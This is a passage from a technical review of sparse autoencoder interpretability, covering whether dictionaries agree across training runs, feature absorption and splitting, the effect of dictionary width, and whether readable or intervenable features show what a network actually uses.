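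Murphy and Brostow also explain why the angles within each model are meaningful. Because of the normalization step, the weights can absorb a rotation of the residual stream but not a stretch, which would change the lengths of different inputs by different factors. This fixes the angles in one model but doesn't explain why two models should have similar ones. They conjecture that models learn the same relations between concepts because they learn from the same world.

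A rotation can also align models trained on different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), searching another language's model for the matching item succeeded 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% after a Procrustes rotation. A more flexible linear map had a lower squared error but found fewer correct matches, possibly because it distorts angles.

*SharedSAE* (2026) avoids the need for a rotation by training one autoencoder on several models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the autoencoder selects active features jointly across models, so each feature has the same index in all of them. This makes features easy to compare, but the agreement is partly built in, so it is not independent evidence that the models use the same features.

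Procrustes alignment can't resolve differences between the dictionaries of two autoencoders trained on the same language model. Both autoencoders receive the same activations, so A equals B and the best rotation, Q, is the identity, however much the dictionaries differ. Between two models, Q still depends only on the activations. For the six school subjects, Procrustes alignment would find, with almost no error, the 45-degree turn and flipped axis that connect the two sets of loadings, whether students have one general ability, two separate ones or neither.

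## Whether a unique dictionary is an interpretable one

Identification constraints directly address only whether separate training runs produce the same dictionary. Even if a new method achieved this, researchers would not yet know whether the language model uses the dictionary's features in its own computation, or whether people can interpret them, meaning that a short description predicts when each feature is active.

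### Agreement, use and readability

Principal components can be unique without matching the underlying features. They are unique up to sign as long as the variances along them differ, so every run of the algorithm returns the same ones. But if two independent, equally strong features have atoms 60 degrees apart, the principal components lie along the sum and difference of those atoms, and neither component matches either feature.

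Runs can also disagree even when each is close to the truth. In Song and colleagues' simulation with twice as many atoms as true features, each run's dictionary contained nearly all the true features, but the surplus atoms differed between runs.

Features with identical atoms can still have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested pairs of features in vision models. A pair passed if removing either feature changed the output similarly, meaning that the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. The test was also run on copies of the autoencoders that kept every atom but in which the encoder vectors were shuffled among the features. All of these pairs had a cosine similarity of 1, but none passed. Among ordinary pairs from different seeds, between 12% and 70% passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

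A strict enough standard of agreement predicts the effect fairly well. A rule that required a cosine of at least 0.96 between atoms and 0.71 between encoder vectors was wrong about at most 3.4% of the pairs in any setting. But passing this rule shows only that two autoencoders provide the same edit. Removing almost any direction changes a network's output somewhat, whether or not the network uses that direction as a unit.

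### Why a feature inside another cannot survive

The best evidence that a dictionary can be reproducible and still misleading is Dorrell's optimality condition for the L1 loss, which rules out a feature that is active only when another is. To derive this, let atom d₁ represent dogs and atom d₂ labradors, with activations z₁ and z₂, and let c be the cosine between the atoms. Since every labrador is a dog, z₂ is zero whenever z₁ is.

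Now choose a small number t. On every input, lower the dog activation by tz₂, and add td₁ to the labrador atom. The reconstruction stays the same:

(z₁ − tz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ + td₁) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂.

If t is small enough, the dog activation never becomes negative, because we lower it only where it was positive. The new labrador atom has a length of about 1 + tc. To bring it back to length one, we divide the atom by this number and multiply z₂ by it. The L1 norm of the code therefore changes by about

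−tz₂ + tcz₂ = −t(1 − c)z₂.

This is negative on every input with a labrador unless c = 1, in which case the two atoms are identical. If a dictionary has separate features for dogs and labradors, and the labrador feature is active only when the dog feature is, then some small change to the dictionary always reduces its loss, so it is not a local optimum.

If the labrador feature is sometimes active while the dog feature is off, the same change would make some dog activations negative. We can prevent this by raising the dog activation on all inputs by tM, where M is the largest value of z₂ while the dog feature is off, and correcting the offset b to match. That adds tM to the L1 norm of every code, while the saving averages t(1 − c)z̄₂, where z̄₂ is the mean of z₂. The change does not pay if

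1 − c ≤ M / z̄₂.

Making the opposite change gives a lower limit, m / z̄₂ ≤ 1 − c, where m is the smallest value of z₂ while the dog feature is off. Dorrell's full condition treats all features together. For a chosen feature, the values of 1 − c between its atom and each of the others form a point in a space with one dimension per other feature. Each input on which the chosen feature is off gives another point, whose coordinates are the other features' activations divided by their means. The first point must lie in the convex hull of the points from these inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With two features, the hull is the interval between the two limits.

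A hierarchy with exceptions can easily satisfy the condition. If the atoms are perpendicular and the labrador feature is active on 1% of inputs with strength one, a single input with z₂ = 0.01 and no dog is enough. But even a hierarchy with more exceptions distorts the dictionary. Suppose two perpendicular features have strength one when active, λ is 0.1, and the narrower feature occurs without the broader one in 20% of its uses. Tilting the narrower atom towards the broader one by δ radians lowers the loss by about λδ on inputs that contain both, but raises it by about δ² on the exceptions, which the atom no longer fits exactly. The best tilt is roughly 10 degrees, and it would be larger if exceptions were rarer. Every run that reached this optimum would find the same slightly wrong direction.

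### Splitting and absorption

An optimal dictionary can represent dogs and labradors in two ways. In feature splitting, it drops the general dog feature and has one feature for each breed. In feature absorption, it keeps a dog feature that is off whenever the animal is a labrador, and the labrador atom includes the dog direction. Both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, which the condition usually permits. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

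The problem remains if the dictionary has no atom for labradors. Dorrell derives a similar condition for what the reconstruction misses, which implies that a dog atom must then tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the network represents dogs and labradors in perpendicular directions.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced absorption in a simulation with four perpendicular features and four atoms. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature (the narrow one) occur only when another (the broad one) did. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features, but the broad feature's atom no longer activated when the narrow feature was active, and the narrow feature's atom became the sum of both features.

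They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in a public autoencoder seems to detect words that start with S fairly well, but it does not activate on "short". Another feature, which responds to various spellings of "short", activates instead. This second feature's atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier uses for initial S, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. However, it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

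To see whether this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off features one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other. After they removed the initial-S direction from that feature's atom, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the initial-S direction on this word, even though the feature that a researcher would have labelled "starts with S" did not activate.

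Absorption is systematic, not an accident of the random seed. Dorrell's proof covers only the L1 loss, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not remove it. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise fail to activate on some examples of deception, and retraining would not necessarily reveal this, because other runs may miss the same examples.

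### The answer depends on the width

Adding atoms to an L1 dictionary does not make it converge on a final list of features. If an input activates two atoms that point in different directions, their activations add up to more than the length of the vector they produce, by the triangle inequality. A single atom pointing in that vector's direction would give the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty. Given enough atoms, the best dictionary therefore has a separate atom for every direction in which an input lies more than λ/2 from the offset b.

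In this limit, uniqueness becomes easy. Dorrell shows that with at least N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N inputs, one can restate the problem so that every local minimum is global. As λ approaches zero, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs, which is unique unless all the inputs lie on one line. Every run that reached the optimum would then find the same directions, but the dictionary would be little more than a list of the training data. For hundreds of millions of tokens, the guarantee would require about 10¹⁷ atoms, which is too many to train. The limit still shows that the objective leads towards perfect agreement between runs and away from general concepts.

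In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of width at realistic sizes. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness mainly by stitching, which inserts features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same layer. If reconstruction improves, the inserted feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the insertion duplicates it.

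Among GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 atoms, the larger ones had both new features and variants of features found in smaller ones. For example, the 1,536-atom dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the 768-atom dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Many others were narrower versions of the smaller dictionary's features, and some resembled several of those features at once.

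Features of the last kind suggest that larger dictionaries combine concepts as well as splitting them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes:

| Dictionary | Atoms | Active atoms for a blue square | L1 norm, if blue and square are perpendicular with strength one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One atom per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

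Colour and shape can be independent here, so the problem can also affect structures that aren't hierarchies. Training runs with six atoms could all learn the same features, as could runs with nine, but the six-atom features would differ from the nine-atom ones.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a large dictionary. It approximated each atom by about four of 2,304 "meta-atoms". The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms, a language model picked the atom from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

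The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so the Einstein atom may also contain something specific to Einstein. It also doesn't show that the meta-atoms are the real units, because they come from another sparse autoencoder with its own biases. But it does cast doubt on the idea that the atoms of a large dictionary are the smallest parts of the representation. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, which is reasonable for a tool but means giving up on a single list of features.

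### A feature can change its meaning on new text

Researchers can also use the conditions to check whether a dictionary suits their data. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an L1 autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 and found no violations on its training text or on English Wikipedia. When Dorrell fed the same autoencoder activations from other layers, 22 pairs violated the conditions at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

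Text in other languages and computer code also produced violations. One feature responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". Features for English grammar almost always occur without it on English text, but never on French Wikipedia, where it is active much more often. On Python code, a feature for islands and beaches is active within indentation, and only when a feature for stray spaces is also active.

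All these tests used the same dictionary and encoder, so disagreement between runs could not have affected the results. A label such as "islands" can be accurate on the training text and wrong on code. One token can be enough for a pair to pass the test, so finding no violations on similar text does not show that labels carry over.

### Readable features of random networks

Readability is just as weak a guide to what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

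The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, and the gap was wider for small models. In a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test could detect meaningless features. A network with random weights still passes the test because it processes the same token similarly each time. A feature that responds to one word therefore has a short, accurate description, even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

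Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, features responded to a greater variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed close to single tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have found something in a trained model, not that they find nothing there.

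Features can also be readable without being reproducible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started each atom in a random direction and required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with that direction throughout training. Two atoms from different runs that start in unrelated directions and move as far as this rule allows towards the same true feature have a cosine of only about 0.4 with each other. Yet on Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

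### The case for stability

Song and colleagues argue that the field should prioritize agreement between runs, but they do not claim that agreement is enough. Their strongest point is that much other work already depends on this agreement. A researcher who removes a feature to make a model forget something, or who traces a computation through a chain of features, assumes that those features did not arise by chance in one run. Song and colleagues answer the objection that useful interpretation does not require perfect agreement by saying that claims about causes or safety need some stated and measured level of it.

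This argument holds even if every stable dictionary contains absorbed features. A reproducible error is easier to study than one that changes with each run, and Chanin and colleagues could describe absorption because it follows a pattern. But Song and colleagues also suggest that a feature that keeps reappearing is more likely to be a stable abstraction from the data than an artefact. Their suggestion is right about artefacts of initialization, but it does not apply to artefacts of the objective, which reappear for the same reason that a good feature would.

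Stability is also a useful filter. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text and have little effect on reconstruction or prediction. But rare features are the least stable, so the filter may also discard some that are important. Stability also doesn't guarantee a more useful autoencoder, since the most reproducible versions of the identifiable autoencoder did not score best on downstream tests.

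The history of varimax is somewhat encouraging. Psychologists used it for decades because the rotated factors made sense to them, before Rohe and Zeng proved that it can recover real factors. The readable features of sparse autoencoders might also turn out to reflect real factors. However, the proof assumes independent factors, which excludes the hierarchies that cause absorption. Readable features are also weaker evidence of real factors now that random networks are known to produce them.

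### Evidence that the network uses a feature

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several steps between finding a feature and explaining a computation. Information may be present in the activations without the network using it. An intervention can show that the network depends on a component, but not what the component does. If researchers remove an attention head, for instance, later parts of the network may partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's role with the network's response to its loss. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation a component performs, and predicting which later quantities should and should not change.

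The experiment on "short" comes close to this standard. Chanin and colleagues hypothesized that one component of an atom carried the information about the first letter. When they removed only that component, the effect disappeared, as they had predicted. A unique dictionary would make such experiments easier to repeat, but the evidence that the model uses the direction comes from the intervention.

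Interventions also need a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues tested replacing some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The autoencoder whose atoms had to stay near random directions scored 0.73, and the ordinary one scored 0.72. Even atoms fixed in random directions scored about 0.6. The choice of features to swap is learned, and with 73,728 atoms to choose from, almost any dictionary apparently contains a suitable combination. Success is therefore weak evidence that the individual atoms are units the network uses.

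Networks whose subject matter is fully known allow a more direct check. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They caution that language may differ, because many words and concepts are rare in the text itself and a random network can preserve that sparsity.

In simulations, we know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, although all four explained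 about 71% of the variance. The features were independent, so the test could not detect absorption. Chanin and colleagues did include a hierarchy in their simulation, and the autoencoder got the narrow feature wrong even though it had only four features to find in fifty dimensions.
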